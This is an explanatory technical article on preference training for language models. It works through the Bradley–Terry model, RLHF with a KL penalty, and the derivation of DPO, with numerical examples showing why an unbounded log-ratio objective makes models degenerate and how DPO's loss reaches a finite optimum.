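# Training language models to raise the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones

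## Response probabilities, preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

Pairwise preference training fine-tunes a language model on comparisons. Each training example has a prompt and two responses, one of which a judge preferred, and training makes the preferred response more probable relative to the other. Developers apply it to models that have already learned to predict text from a large corpus and, in most cases, to imitate good answers to instructions. The best-known method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Llama 3 Instruct, Nemotron 4 340B and the later Tülu models were all trained with DPO or a variant of it, according to *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on training models from human feedback. The variants use different formulas, but all of them work on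 the probabilities that a model assigns to whole responses, and many use the Bradley–Terry model of comparisons, published in 1952.

### The probability of a whole response

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. At each step, the network outputs a number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Logits can be any real numbers, so the softmax function converts them into probabilities by taking the exponential of each logit and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials.

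P(token i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, their sum is 11.11, and the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Since the probabilities must sum to one, a token can gain probability only if others lose it.

A response y to a prompt x is a sequence of tokens y_1, y_2, …, y_T, the last of them a marker that ends the text. Its probability is the product of the token probabilities, each one conditional on the prompt and on the tokens already written:

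π(y | x) = π(y_1 | x) × π(y_2 | x, y_1) × … × π(y_T | x, y_1, …, y_{T−1})

The letter π stands for "policy", a reinforcement learning term. Here the policy is the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over all possible responses to a prompt.

Products of this kind shrink very fast. Take a response in which every token has a probability of 0.8, which is a fairly confident model. After 100 tokens the product is 0.8^100, about 2 in 10 billion. After 500 tokens it is about 3.5 × 10^−49, smaller than the smallest positive number that the common 32-bit format can hold, so a computer would round it to zero. Lambert, in *Course Prereqs*, gives this underflow as one reason for working with logarithms, the other being that sums are easier to differentiate than products. The logarithm turns the product into a sum:

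log π(y | x) = Σ_t log π(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1})

With natural logarithms, each token of probability 0.8 contributes −0.223, so the log-probability is −22.3 for the 100-token response and −111.6 for the 500-token response, both well within the range a computer can represent.

A low probability therefore doesn't mean a response is bad, since almost any particular paragraph is improbable, even an excellent one. Comparing responses is more informative. If one response has a log-probability of −22.3 and another −23.0, the difference of 0.7 means that the model is about twice as likely to write the first (e^0.7 ≈ 2), however small both probabilities are. This difference, log π(y_w | x) − log π(y_l | x), is the log-ratio of the two responses. Each extra token adds another negative term to a response's log-probability, so length affects these comparisons. Some of the variants try to remove this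 effect.

### What a preference pair records

In *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) write preference data as triplets (x, y_w, y_l), where x is the prompt, y_w is the preferred ("winning") response and y_l is the rejected ("losing") one. Many papers say "chosen" instead of "preferred". In *Lecture 2* of the course that accompanies his textbook, Lambert gives an example with two answers to a request to explain in one sentence why the sky is blue. One answer names Rayleigh scattering and says the atmosphere scatters short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The other attributes the colour to light interacting with "the atmosphere and stuff". An annotator picks the first, and the pair goes into the training set.

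The annotator may be a paid professional or a user of a chat product that shows two answers side by side. Lambert reports that in most popular public datasets, however, a strong AI model judged the outputs of other models. Some pairs need no judge. In mathematics, a program can check solutions and pair a correct one with an incorrect one. For an instruction such as "respond in all lowercase", developers can sample a preferred response with the instruction and a rejected one without it, then store both with the prompt that contains the instruction. The datasets for the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 use responses from a model with 32 billion parameters as the preferred ones and responses from a model with 0.6 billion as the rejected ones.

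Developers collect comparisons because judging responses is easier than writing them. Lambert's *Lecture 8* illustrates this with two poems about a goldfish. A person who could not write a good one can still say which is better. Each comparison holds little information, however. Annotators often grade their preference on a scale, which had eight points in Anthropic's early work, but according to Lambert's *Preference Data*, reward model training there, as elsewhere, reduced the grade to a single bit. That bit records only which response was preferred. Both may be wrong, with one less wrong or more clearly written. A method that adjusts the ratio of the two responses' probabilities uses only this relative judgment.

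The source of the two texts also matters. On-policy pairs are sampled from the model about to be trained or a recent checkpoint of it, and off-policy pairs come from elsewhere. The RLHF Book's *Definitions* notes that this usage is looser than in reinforcement learning proper, where on-policy data must come from the model's exact current state.

The simplest way to use a preference pair is to train on the preferred response and ignore the rejected one. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does this by training the model to imitate the preferred response, minimising the cross-entropy loss −log π(y_w | x). In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) fine-tuned OPT-350M, a model with 350 million parameters, on only the preferred responses in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of compared dialogue responses. They tracked the log-probabilities of both preferred and rejected responses during training. The two rose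 together, and at times a rejected response became more probable than its preferred counterpart.

Hong and colleagues attribute the rise in the probability of rejected responses to the lack of any penalty on them. This does not fully explain the rise, since softmax takes probability away from every token except the one in the training text. They also observe that training on dialogue moves the whole model towards dialogue, which explains the rest. The same weights produce both responses, and two replies to one message share much of their vocabulary and manner. The evidence comes from one small model and one dataset, so it cannot show how large the effect is elsewhere. A model that already writes fluent dialogue has less of this general shift left to make.

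### From scores to preference probabilities

To use the rejected response, a method needs some account of how comparisons relate to quality. The usual one rests on two elementary notions. The odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p), so a probability of 0.75 corresponds to odds of 3 to 1. The logistic function, also known as the sigmoid, converts any real number into a probability:

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

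The logistic function σ(z) is 0.5 at z = 0, 0.73 at z = 1 and 0.88 at z = 2, and it approaches one as z grows and zero as z falls. It converts the logarithm of the odds back into a probability. For example, odds of 3 to 1 have a logarithm of about 1.10, and σ(1.10) = 0.75.

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry's model of 1952, which Ernst Zermelo had already studied in the 1920s for tournaments, assumes that each competitor has a hidden positive strength and wins with a probability equal to its share of the two strengths. A player of strength 3 beats a player of strength 1 three times in four. For language models the competitors are responses, and it is convenient to write each strength as the exponential of a score r(x, y), which may then be any real number:

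P(y_w preferred to y_l | x) = exp(r(x, y_w)) / [exp(r(x, y_w)) + exp(r(x, y_l))] = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

The middle expression is a softmax over two items. Dividing its numerator and denominator by exp(r(x, y_w)) gives the logistic form on the right. The log-odds of a preference therefore equal the difference between the two scores.

The Bradley–Terry model's predictions depend only on the difference between the two responses' scores. Adding a constant c to both scores multiplies every exponential in the formula by e^c, which cancels. Scores of 2 and 1 therefore predict a preference for the first response with probability 0.73, and so do scores of 102 and 101. More generally, Rafailov and colleagues state that two scoring functions that differ only by a function of the prompt, f(x), predict exactly the same preferences. The constant can therefore vary from prompt to prompt, and no number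 of comparisons between responses to the same prompt can determine it, so a score of 5 on one prompt and 3 on another does not show that the first response is better.

The formula also assumes that preference odds multiply. If people prefer one response to a second at odds of 3 to 1, and the second to a third at the same odds, they must prefer the first to the third at odds of 9 to 1. Human judgments may not follow this rule, and some are circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, which no set of scores can reproduce. Lambert calls the model "a useful approximation, not a law of nature". Comparisons are also scarcer than in the model's original setting. Tournament players meet repeatedly, whereas a typical response appears in very few comparisons, so a neural network has to infer its score from other texts. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based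 Large Language Model Alignment*, examine why the model should apply to such sparse data and derive a convergence rate for the estimates when a deep network supplies the scores. Their result concerns estimation and leaves open whether people's preferences fit the model.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Before DPO, the standard way to put such scores to use was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the outline that Rafailov and colleagues give, developers start from a model after SFT, sample pairs of responses from it and have people label them. They then fit a reward model, usually the same network with an added layer that outputs a single score, by minimising −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over the pairs. This loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.13 when the preferred response leads by 2 and 2.13 when it trails by 2. In the last stage the policy writes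 responses of its own, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to maximise the average of r(x, y) minus a penalty, β × KL(π ‖ π_ref). The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy of the model as it stood after SFT. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from it:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y | x) log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

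This is the average, over responses sampled from the policy, of the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for the response to the reference model's. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The penalty keeps the policy close to text that the reward model scores accurately and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model. The undetermined constant in the scores doesn't change which policy is best, because adding f(x) to every reward for a prompt x raises the average reward for that prompt by f(x) whatever the policy writes. DPO starts from the same objective but fits the policy directly to the preference pairs, without a separate reward model.

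### A prompt with four responses

A real prompt has too many possible responses to list, but if we invent a prompt with only four, we can track the probability of every response.

| Response | Status | Reference probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | preferred | 0.20 |
| B | rejected | 0.40 |
| C | good, never compared | 0.30 |
| D | bad, never compared | 0.10 |

The ratio of A's probability to B's is 0.20 / 0.40 = 0.5, and the log-ratio is −0.69, so before preference training the model generates the rejected response twice as often as the preferred one. This ratio is different from the odds in the Bradley–Terry model, which describe the judges' preferences. If judges pick A over B three times in four, the odds of preference are 3 and A's score is 1.10 higher than B's, regardless of how often the model generates each response.

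Training the model only to imitate A might double A's probability to 0.40. If the other three shrink in proportion, B falls to 0.30, C to 0.225 and D to 0.075, and the ratio of A to B rises to 1.33. The good response C and the bad response D each lose a quarter of their probability, because nothing in the data distinguishes them. The KL divergence of this new policy from the reference model is 0.4 × log 2 + 0.6 × log 0.75, or about 0.105. Swapping the two distributions gives about 0.092, so the order of the arguments matters.

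Proportional shrinkage is only one possibility. A network with shared weights might instead assign probabilities of 0.30 to A, 0.50 to B, 0.15 to C and 0.05 to D. The preferred response, A, and the rejected response, B, would then both be more probable than before, as in the experiment with OPT-350M, and the ratio of A to B would rise only from 0.5 to 0.6.

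## Why simply maximising the ratio goes wrong

The most direct way to use both responses in a pair is to make the log-ratio itself the training objective and maximise its average over the dataset:

J(π) = average over pairs of [log π(y_w | x) − log π(y_l | x)]

This objective needs neither a reward model nor a reference model. Rafailov and colleagues call it a "naive probability ratio objective" and report that it makes language models degenerate. This happens because the logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, so a model can always increase J by making a rejected response less likely.

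### The gradient of the log-ratio

Suppose that each response in the four-response example has its own logit, which training can adjust freely. The log-probability of response i is then z_i − log Σ_j exp(z_j). The sum is the same for all four responses, so it cancels in the log-ratio:

log π(A) − log π(B) = z_A − z_B

The gradient is therefore +1 for A's logit, −1 for B's, and 0 for C's and D's. It doesn't depend on the probabilities, so it is as large when A is a million times more probable than B as it was at the start.

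Two similar-looking objectives behave differently. Imitating only the preferred response means maximising log π(y_w | x), which cannot exceed 0 and reaches 0 when the model always writes y_w. Its gradient is 1 − π(A) for A's logit and minus the response's own probability for each of the others. The difference of the two probabilities, π(y_w | x) − π(y_l | x), always lies between −1 and 1. It equals the average reward of a policy that earns 1 for writing A, loses 1 for writing B and gets nothing for C or D. The gradient for each logit is the response's probability multiplied by the gap between its own reward and the average reward. At the starting probabilities, the three objectives give these gradients:

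| Objective | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Imitation of A | +0.80 | −0.40 | −0.30 | −0.10 |
| Difference of probabilities | +0.24 | −0.32 | +0.06 | +0.02 |

Once A has a probability of 0.99 and B has a probability of 0.0001, imitation and the difference of probabilities both push A's logit up by only about 0.01 and barely move B's. But the log-ratio still pushes A's logit up by 1 and B's down by 1.

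Maximising the difference of probabilities instead can make training very slow, because the gradient for each response is multiplied by that response's probability, which may be 10^−10 or far less. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, point out that a model maximising its true average reward takes a long time to learn good responses that it rarely writes. Taking logarithms removes this problem for preferred responses, but it also removes the factor that shrinks the gradient for rejected responses as they become less likely.

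### Repeated steps on the four responses

One step of size 1 adds 1 to A's logit and subtracts 1 from B's. This multiplies A's exponential by e (about 2.72) and divides B's by e. The starting probabilities 0.20, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.10 become the unnormalised values 0.544, 0.147, 0.30 and 0.10. These sum to 1.091, so dividing each by 1.091 gives the new probabilities. Later steps repeat the calculation.

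| Steps | A | B | C | D | A / B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.498 | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.092 | 3.7 |
| 2 | 0.765 | 0.028 | 0.155 | 0.052 | 27 |
| 5 | 0.987 | 0.00009 | 0.010 | 0.003 | 11,000 |
| 10 | 0.9999 | 0.000000004 | 0.00007 | 0.00002 | 240 million |

Each step multiplies the ratio by e², about 7.4, which adds 2 to the log-ratio. After five steps the model writes A almost every time, and a user would notice no difference from further training. Yet the tenth step raises the objective as much as the first did. The probability of C, a good response, shrinks in the same proportion as that of D, a bad one.

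A's probability must rise in this example. Its new value is e × 0.20 divided by 1.091, and that divisor is an average of e, 1/e and 1, weighted by the old probabilities of A, B and the other two responses together. This average always lies between 1/e and e, so A gains probability and B loses it. The argument requires a separate logit for each response. In a network, where all responses share parameters, the preferred response can lose probability while the ratio rises.

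The model assigns logits to individual tokens, and maximising the ratio pushes on them unevenly. After the two responses diverge, their tokens follow different texts and come from different softmaxes, so the softmax normalising sums no longer cancel in the ratio. The gradient of the log ratio with respect to the logit of a preferred token with probability p is 1 − p, which shrinks towards zero as the token becomes certain. For a rejected token, the gradient is −(1 − p), so the objective pushes the logit down harder as the token becomes less likely, from −0.2 when p is 0.8 to −0.99 when p is 0.01.

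Averaging the log-ratio over many pairs doesn't stop it from growing without limit. Suppose a model is trained on 1,000 pairs, and an update lowers the log-probability of one 500-token rejected response by 5,000, or 10 per token, while reducing the log-ratio of each of the other 999 pairs by 4. The average still rises by about 1, although the model now separates those 999 pairs less well. The objective also ignores how strongly judges prefer one response. If three in four judges choose A, the average over their comparisons is half of z_A − z_B, which can also grow without limit. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the same votes would imply a finite score difference of 1.10.

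### Collapse in trained models

Research on machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular training texts from a model, has tested the rejected half of the objective alone. A common method, gradient ascent, lowers log π(y | x) for every text to be forgotten. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) applied it to Llama-2-7B-chat, which they had first trained on question-and-answer pairs about 200 invented authors. When the task was to forget 1% of the authors, forgetting was best after six gradient steps and then got much worse. In the 5% task, the model's general usefulness quickly fell to zero and its answers became gibberish.

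Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how fast the model moves away from its starting point. They prove that in a logistic regression, gradient ascent moves the parameters a distance proportional to the number of steps. If each text is given a weight that shrinks as the text becomes less probable than it was under the reference model, the distance grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. The proof covers a much simpler model than a language model, but the experiments show the same contrast.

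Including a preferred response in each pair may not be enough to keep the model fluent. The preferred half of J can never contribute more than 0, whereas the rejected half can add to J without limit. In the unlearning results, gradient ascent collapsed in the 1% task even with an added loss that rewarded correct answers about the remaining authors, but this is weaker evidence because those answers belonged to other prompts.

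Le Roux and colleagues studied the effect of raising good responses and lowering bad ones together, using REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the log-probability of each sampled response in proportion to its reward. On a fixed dataset with rewards of 1 and −1 and equal numbers of good and bad responses to each prompt, its update follows the gradient of the average log-ratio. When they used it to fine-tune Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, accuracy fell substantially as the model moved away from the one that had written the training responses. DPO did better, but not as well as their own method, which gives a bad response less weight as the model becomes less likely to write it.

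The same algorithm does not keep lowering a response's probability without limit when the model continually samples fresh responses, because a response that has become very improbable rarely appears in the training data again. With a fixed preference dataset, the model trains on the same rejected responses on every pass, and the objective lowers their probability each time.

### Ranking losses with a stopping point

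Comparing good text with bad text is an old idea in language processing, and its earlier versions usually had a limit. *A Primer on Neural Network Models for Natural Language Processing* (2015) describes a margin loss for a correct text x and a corrupted text x′, which a network gives the scores s(x) and s(x′):

max(0, 1 − [s(x) − s(x′)])

When the correct text scores at least 1 higher than the incorrect text, the loss and its gradient are zero. The primer cites Ronan Collobert and Jason Weston's use of this loss in 2008 to learn representations of words. *Natural Language Processing (almost) from Scratch* (2011) also trained language models by pairwise ranking, partly because computing probabilities over a large dictionary took a lot of computation, while a ranking loss needs only scores.

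*Large Margin Neural Language Model* (2018) applied the margin loss to the log-likelihoods of a true sentence and an imperfect machine-generated candidate. The loss therefore depends on the log-ratio of their probabilities, and training on a pair stops once the true sentence's log-likelihood is higher by 1. The training loss fell steadily and rapidly approached zero.

A stopping point keeps training from raising the ratio endlessly, but it does not control what else the model writes. *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (2024) considers the same margin loss for preference pairs and notes that it does not keep gibberish improbable. In the four-response example, a policy that gives A a probability of 0.02, B 0.005 and the bad response D all the rest has a log-ratio of 1.39, which satisfies a margin of 1. The paper proposes adding a loss that keeps reasonable answers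 probable.

*SLIME* (2026), a preference-training method, has a similar term for the preferred response. It also adds a penalty when tokens of the rejected response become extremely improbable. The rationale is that rejected responses are often fluent and partly correct, so suppressing them too far can damage the model's syntax and reasoning.

### Unlikelihood training

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, wanted to stop language models from repeating themselves. Alongside the usual likelihood loss, they penalised unwanted tokens by −log(1 − p), where p is the model's probability for the token. This unlikelihood loss reaches its minimum of 0 when p is 0. Minimising log p also makes a token less likely, but it has no minimum, and its gradient is very different at low probabilities:

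| Probability p of the unwanted token | log p | Downward push from log p | −log(1 − p) | Downward push from −log(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | −2.30 | 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | −4.61 | 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | −6.91 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

If p is the token's probability, the gradient with respect to its logit is p for the unlikelihood loss and 1 − p for log p. The two are equal when p is 0.5, but when p is 0.001 the gradient of log p is about a thousand times larger.

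Welleck and colleagues tried two ways of choosing unwanted tokens. The token-level version penalised words that had appeared earlier in the text, unless they were the correct next word. The sequence-level version had the model write a continuation and penalised tokens in repeated phrases. They trained a 16-layer network on Wikipedia articles and measured repetition by the share of duplicate four-word sequences in its output when it always chose the most probable next word. The share was 0.6% in human text, 44% after ordinary training and 28% with the token-level loss. It fell to 6% after 1,500 further updates, about half using the sequence-level loss and the rest the token-level loss.

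Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts unseen text, rose only from 25.6 to 26.7 in the model trained with both losses. Crowdworkers preferred its continuations to the original model's in 82% of comparisons when both used beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations at each step. Lowering the probability of unwanted text therefore doesn't necessarily ruin a model. But the likelihood loss on real text was also applied throughout training, so the experiment doesn't isolate the benefit of the bounded penalty.

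### The Unlikelihood baseline in the DPO paper

Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with a baseline that they named Unlikelihood, citing Welleck and colleagues. Their main text describes it as maximising the probability of y_w and minimising that of y_l, which could also describe the difference of probabilities. The appendix is more precise: the baseline maximises log p(y_w | x) and minimises log p(y_l | x). It has no log(1 − p) term, so it shares a name with the bounded loss of 2019 but not its formula. An optional coefficient α, between 0 and 1, multiplies the rejected term:

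log π(y_w | x) − α log π(y_l | x)

Consider an objective equal to the preferred response's log-probability minus α times the rejected response's. At α = 1 this is the plain log-ratio, and at α = 0 it is imitation of the preferred response. For any positive α, the objective has no maximum because it keeps increasing as the rejected response's log-probability falls. Even at α = 0.05, lowering that log-probability by 100 adds 5 to the objective.

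"Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model" tests an unlikelihood baseline, which maximises the probability of preferred responses and minimises that of rejected ones, with a coefficient α on the second term. It tries α at 0.05, 0.1, 0.5 and 1 on a task in which GPT-2 large continues the first few words of film reviews and a classifier prefers the more positive continuation. In the full sweep of 22 runs across all methods, DPO achieved the best trade-off between reward and KL divergence from the reference model. The paper omits the baseline from its summarisation and dialogue comparisons because the baseline's responses were generally meaningless, which it attributes to "unconstrained likelihood *minimization*".

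The appendix shows two of the baseline's attempts to summarise Reddit posts. One post is by a man whose new girlfriend had not answered his messages, and the summary is "girl" followed by "when" repeated many times. The other is about a man who accidentally kicked an old woman at a funeral, and the summary is a fragment about a woman tripping, followed by the same repeated word. The baseline takes its name from a loss that was designed to prevent this kind of repetition.

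Rafailov and colleagues cite these samples as evidence that DPO needs its per-pair weight, which makes updates smaller for pairs that the model already separates well. The samples fit that explanation but are weak evidence for it. The caption gives the sampling temperature, 1.0, but not α, so the samples may not come from a model trained on the plain log-ratio. Two outputs also cannot show how early in training the collapse began. Le Roux and colleagues note that stopping early can reduce the damage from an unbounded objective, but the model then learns less from the bad responses.

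Subtracting the reference model's log-ratio would not by itself have prevented the collapse. The reference model is frozen, so its log-ratio for each pair is a constant and adds nothing to the gradient. Maximising the average of the corrected log-ratio h therefore moves the policy in the same direction as maximising J. A reference model can restrain training only if the loss weights pairs differently depending on their values of h.

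## Direct preference optimization and the role of the reference model

DPO's loss for one preference pair is −log σ(βh), where h, the corrected log-ratio, is the policy's log-ratio minus the reference model's for the same pair. Rafailov and colleagues derived this loss from the RLHF objective. The derivation shows where β and the reference model come from, and what has to be true for DPO to reach the same policy as RLHF.

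### The best policy for a known reward

Suppose the reward function r(x, y) is already known. RLHF looks for the policy with the highest average reward minus β × KL(π ‖ π_ref). The KL divergence is itself an average over the policy's responses, so both terms fit into a single average:

average over y from π of [r(x, y) − β log (π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))]

Maximising this is the same as dividing it by −β and minimising the result. Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), the quantity to minimise is

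average over y from π of log [π(y | x) / (π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β))]

This would be a KL divergence if the denominator were a probability distribution, but its values don't sum to one over all responses. Dividing them by their sum solves the problem. The sum is known as the partition function:

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

and the resulting distribution is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

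The quantity to minimise now equals KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). Since the second term is the same for every policy and the first reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π*, π* is the only optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues credit this solution to earlier work on reinforcement learning. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, goes through the algebra line by line and describes π* as the reference model reweighted by reward.

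In the four-response example, suppose A and C each have a score of 1.10, B has 0 and D has −1.10. The gap between A and B corresponds to judges preferring A to B three times in four. At β = 1, the factor exp(r/β) is 3 for A and C, 1 for B and 1/3 for D. Multiplying these factors by the reference probabilities gives 0.60 for A, 0.40 for B, 0.90 for C and 0.033 for D. These products sum to Z = 1.933, and dividing each by Z gives the best policy's probabilities.

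| Policy | A | B | C | D | A / B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| Best policy, β = 1 | 0.310 | 0.207 | 0.466 | 0.017 | 1.5 |
| Best policy, β = 0.5 | 0.367 | 0.081 | 0.550 | 0.002 | 4.5 |
| Best policy, β = 0.1 | 0.400 | 0.00001 | 0.600 | 6 × 10^−11 | 29,500 |

A and C have equal scores, so C stays one and a half times as probable as A in every row, as it was in the reference model. Even at β = 0.1, the best policy divides its probability between the two good responses.

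Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real language model, because the sum has a term for every possible sequence. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible sequences of 100 tokens.

### From the best policy to a loss on pairs

Rafailov and colleagues avoid the sum by running the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging expresses the reward in terms of the best policy:

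r(x, y) = β log (π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so β log Z(x) appears in both rewards and cancels:

P(y_w preferred to y_l | x) = σ(β log [π*(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π*(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)])

Everything in this expression except π* is known or computable. DPO puts the trainable policy π in its place and looks for the policy that makes the recorded preferences most probable. This is maximum likelihood estimation, the same principle that RLHF uses to fit a reward model, and it gives the loss

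L_DPO = − average over pairs of log σ(βh)

h = [log π(y_w | x) − log π(y_l | x)] − [log π_ref(y_w | x) − log π_ref(y_l | x)]

The loss has the same form as the reward model's, with the score replaced by β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)), the implicit reward. Z also cancels for rankings of three or more responses to one prompt, and Rafailov and colleagues derive a similar loss for that case. It would not cancel in a comparison between responses to two different prompts, because each prompt has its own Z.

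Computing the DPO loss takes four log-probabilities per pair, two from the policy and two from the reference model. Xiao, Wang and colleagues, in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization: Datasets, Theories, Variants, and Applications*, count four models in memory for classic RLHF and two for DPO. Since the reference model never changes, developers can compute its log-probabilities once and store them. Lambert says this cuts peak memory by about half.

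### Equivalent rewards and Theorem 1

DPO can express only rewards of the form β log(π / π_ref) for some policy π. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this restriction doesn't exclude any patterns of preference.

"Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model" calls two reward functions equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt, since comparisons cannot determine that part of a reward. Theorem 1 states that every class of equivalent rewards contains one that DPO can express, provided that β is positive and the reference model gives every response a probability above zero. The proof takes any reward r in the class and subtracts β log Z(x). The resulting reward is still in the class because Z depends only on the prompt, and by the rearranged formula this reward equals β log(π* / π_ref).

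Each class has only one member of this form. If there were two, their policies would differ by a factor that was the same for every response to a prompt. Each policy's probabilities must sum to 1, so that factor has to be 1.

At β = 1 in the example, log Z is 0.66. Subtracting it from the scores 1.10, 0, 1.10 and −1.10 gives implicit rewards of 0.44, −0.66, 0.44 and −1.76. Each is the logarithm of the ratio between the response's new probability and its old one. A goes from 0.20 to 0.310, and log(0.310 / 0.20) is 0.44. B's value fell from 0 to −0.66 although no judge changed their mind about B. A negative implicit reward therefore means only that the policy produces a response less often than the reference model does, which can happen to a decent response when others are better.

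The condition on the reference model is mild, since a softmax over finite logits never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. But the theorem concerns what DPO can represent and doesn't guarantee that training on a particular dataset will find the right policy.

### What the equivalence with RLHF assumes

DPO and RLHF have the same optimum under four premises, one of which is that people's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues identify two approximations behind RLHF. It replaces pairwise preferences with a score for each response, and it assumes that a reward model trained on the collected data will generalise to the responses the policy generates. They describe DPO as avoiding the second approximation, because it trains no separate reward model. DPO still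 depends on the first. It also still requires generalisation, because the policy assigns probabilities to countless responses that nobody compared, and the network has to extrapolate to them from the training pairs.

The derivation also assumes that the policy can be any probability distribution. A real network uses the same limited set of weights for all its responses, so it may be unable to give every pair the ratio that would minimize the loss.

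Determining the policy also requires enough comparisons. If a prompt has four possible responses and judges compare A with B, B with C, and C with D many times each, the data determine three probability ratios. These determine the whole policy because the probabilities sum to one. If judges compare only A with B and C with D, the data don't determine how the probability is divided between the two pairs. A typical dataset has only one pair per prompt.

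It matters less which model generated the pairs, because the Bradley–Terry formula applies to any two responses. Rafailov and colleagues still recommend sampling the pairs from the reference model. When the model that generated the pairs is unavailable, they fine-tune a model on the preferred responses and use it as the reference, so that the reference at least resembles the source of the data.

The last premise is that training reaches the minimum of the loss. Training often ends with the loss well above its minimum, and many trained models still give the rejected response a higher probability than the preferred one.

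### Why DPO does not simply maximise the ratio

Some papers describe DPO as maximising a ratio. *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues, 2024) says the DPO objective is "aiming to maximize the ratio of probabilities for the chosen responses", and *Chain of Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2024) uses nearly the same words. Both papers give the correct loss, so the description may not have affected their training. But that description fits the unbounded objective that made models degenerate, and it is wrong for DPO whenever judges disagree.

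The mistake is understandable, because for a single label −log σ(βh) always falls as h rises. Now suppose a share p of judges prefer A to B and the rest prefer B to A. For the second group the roles of the two responses are reversed, which changes the sign of h, so the expected loss is

−p log σ(βh) − (1 − p) log σ(−βh)

The derivative of the loss with respect to h is β[σ(βh) − p]. As h increases, the loss therefore falls while the policy's implied preference probability, σ(βh), is below p, and rises once it is above p. The table gives the loss for two values of p.

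| βh | Implied preference for A | Loss when 75% prefer A | Loss when everyone prefers A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 1.10 | 0.75 | 0.562 | 0.288 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.627 | 0.127 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 1.018 | 0.018 |

With a 75% majority the minimum is at βh = log(0.75 / 0.25) = 1.10. Pushing the ratio further makes the loss worse, because the quarter of judges who chose B then count as increasingly improbable. In general the minimum is at βh = log(p / (1 − p)), and solving for the policy's ratio gives

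π(y_w | x) / π(y_l | x) = [π_ref(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, prove this formula for the optimum of both DPO and RLHF, assuming Bradley–Terry preferences and perfect optimisation. The target is finite for every p strictly between 0 and 1. In the example the reference ratio is 0.5 and the odds are 3:

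| β | 3^(1/β) | Target ratio of A to B | Target h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.25 | 0.62 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.10 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 4.5 | 2.20 |
| 0.1 | 59,049 | about 29,500 | 10.99 |

At β = 5, the target ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's is below 1, so a policy that fitted the preferences perfectly would still generate the rejected response more often.

If every judge prefers A, p is 1, so the odds and the target are both infinite. The loss in the last column of the table keeps falling towards zero and never starts to rise. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (2024) also points out that changing β does not alter this. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an even split means that the two responses have the same score, so it is correct to leave their ratio where the reference model had it. The same paper, however, describes preferences near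 50–50 as a case where DPO underfits.

Chen and colleagues warn against treating a single person's label, which is poor evidence about p, as a unanimous preference. Most datasets nevertheless record only one rater's choice or the majority's choice for each pair. A majority label makes a three-to-one vote look unanimous. If a policy could set the ratio for every pair separately, it could keep reducing the training loss on such data indefinitely by raising all the ratios, even where the true p was 0.75.

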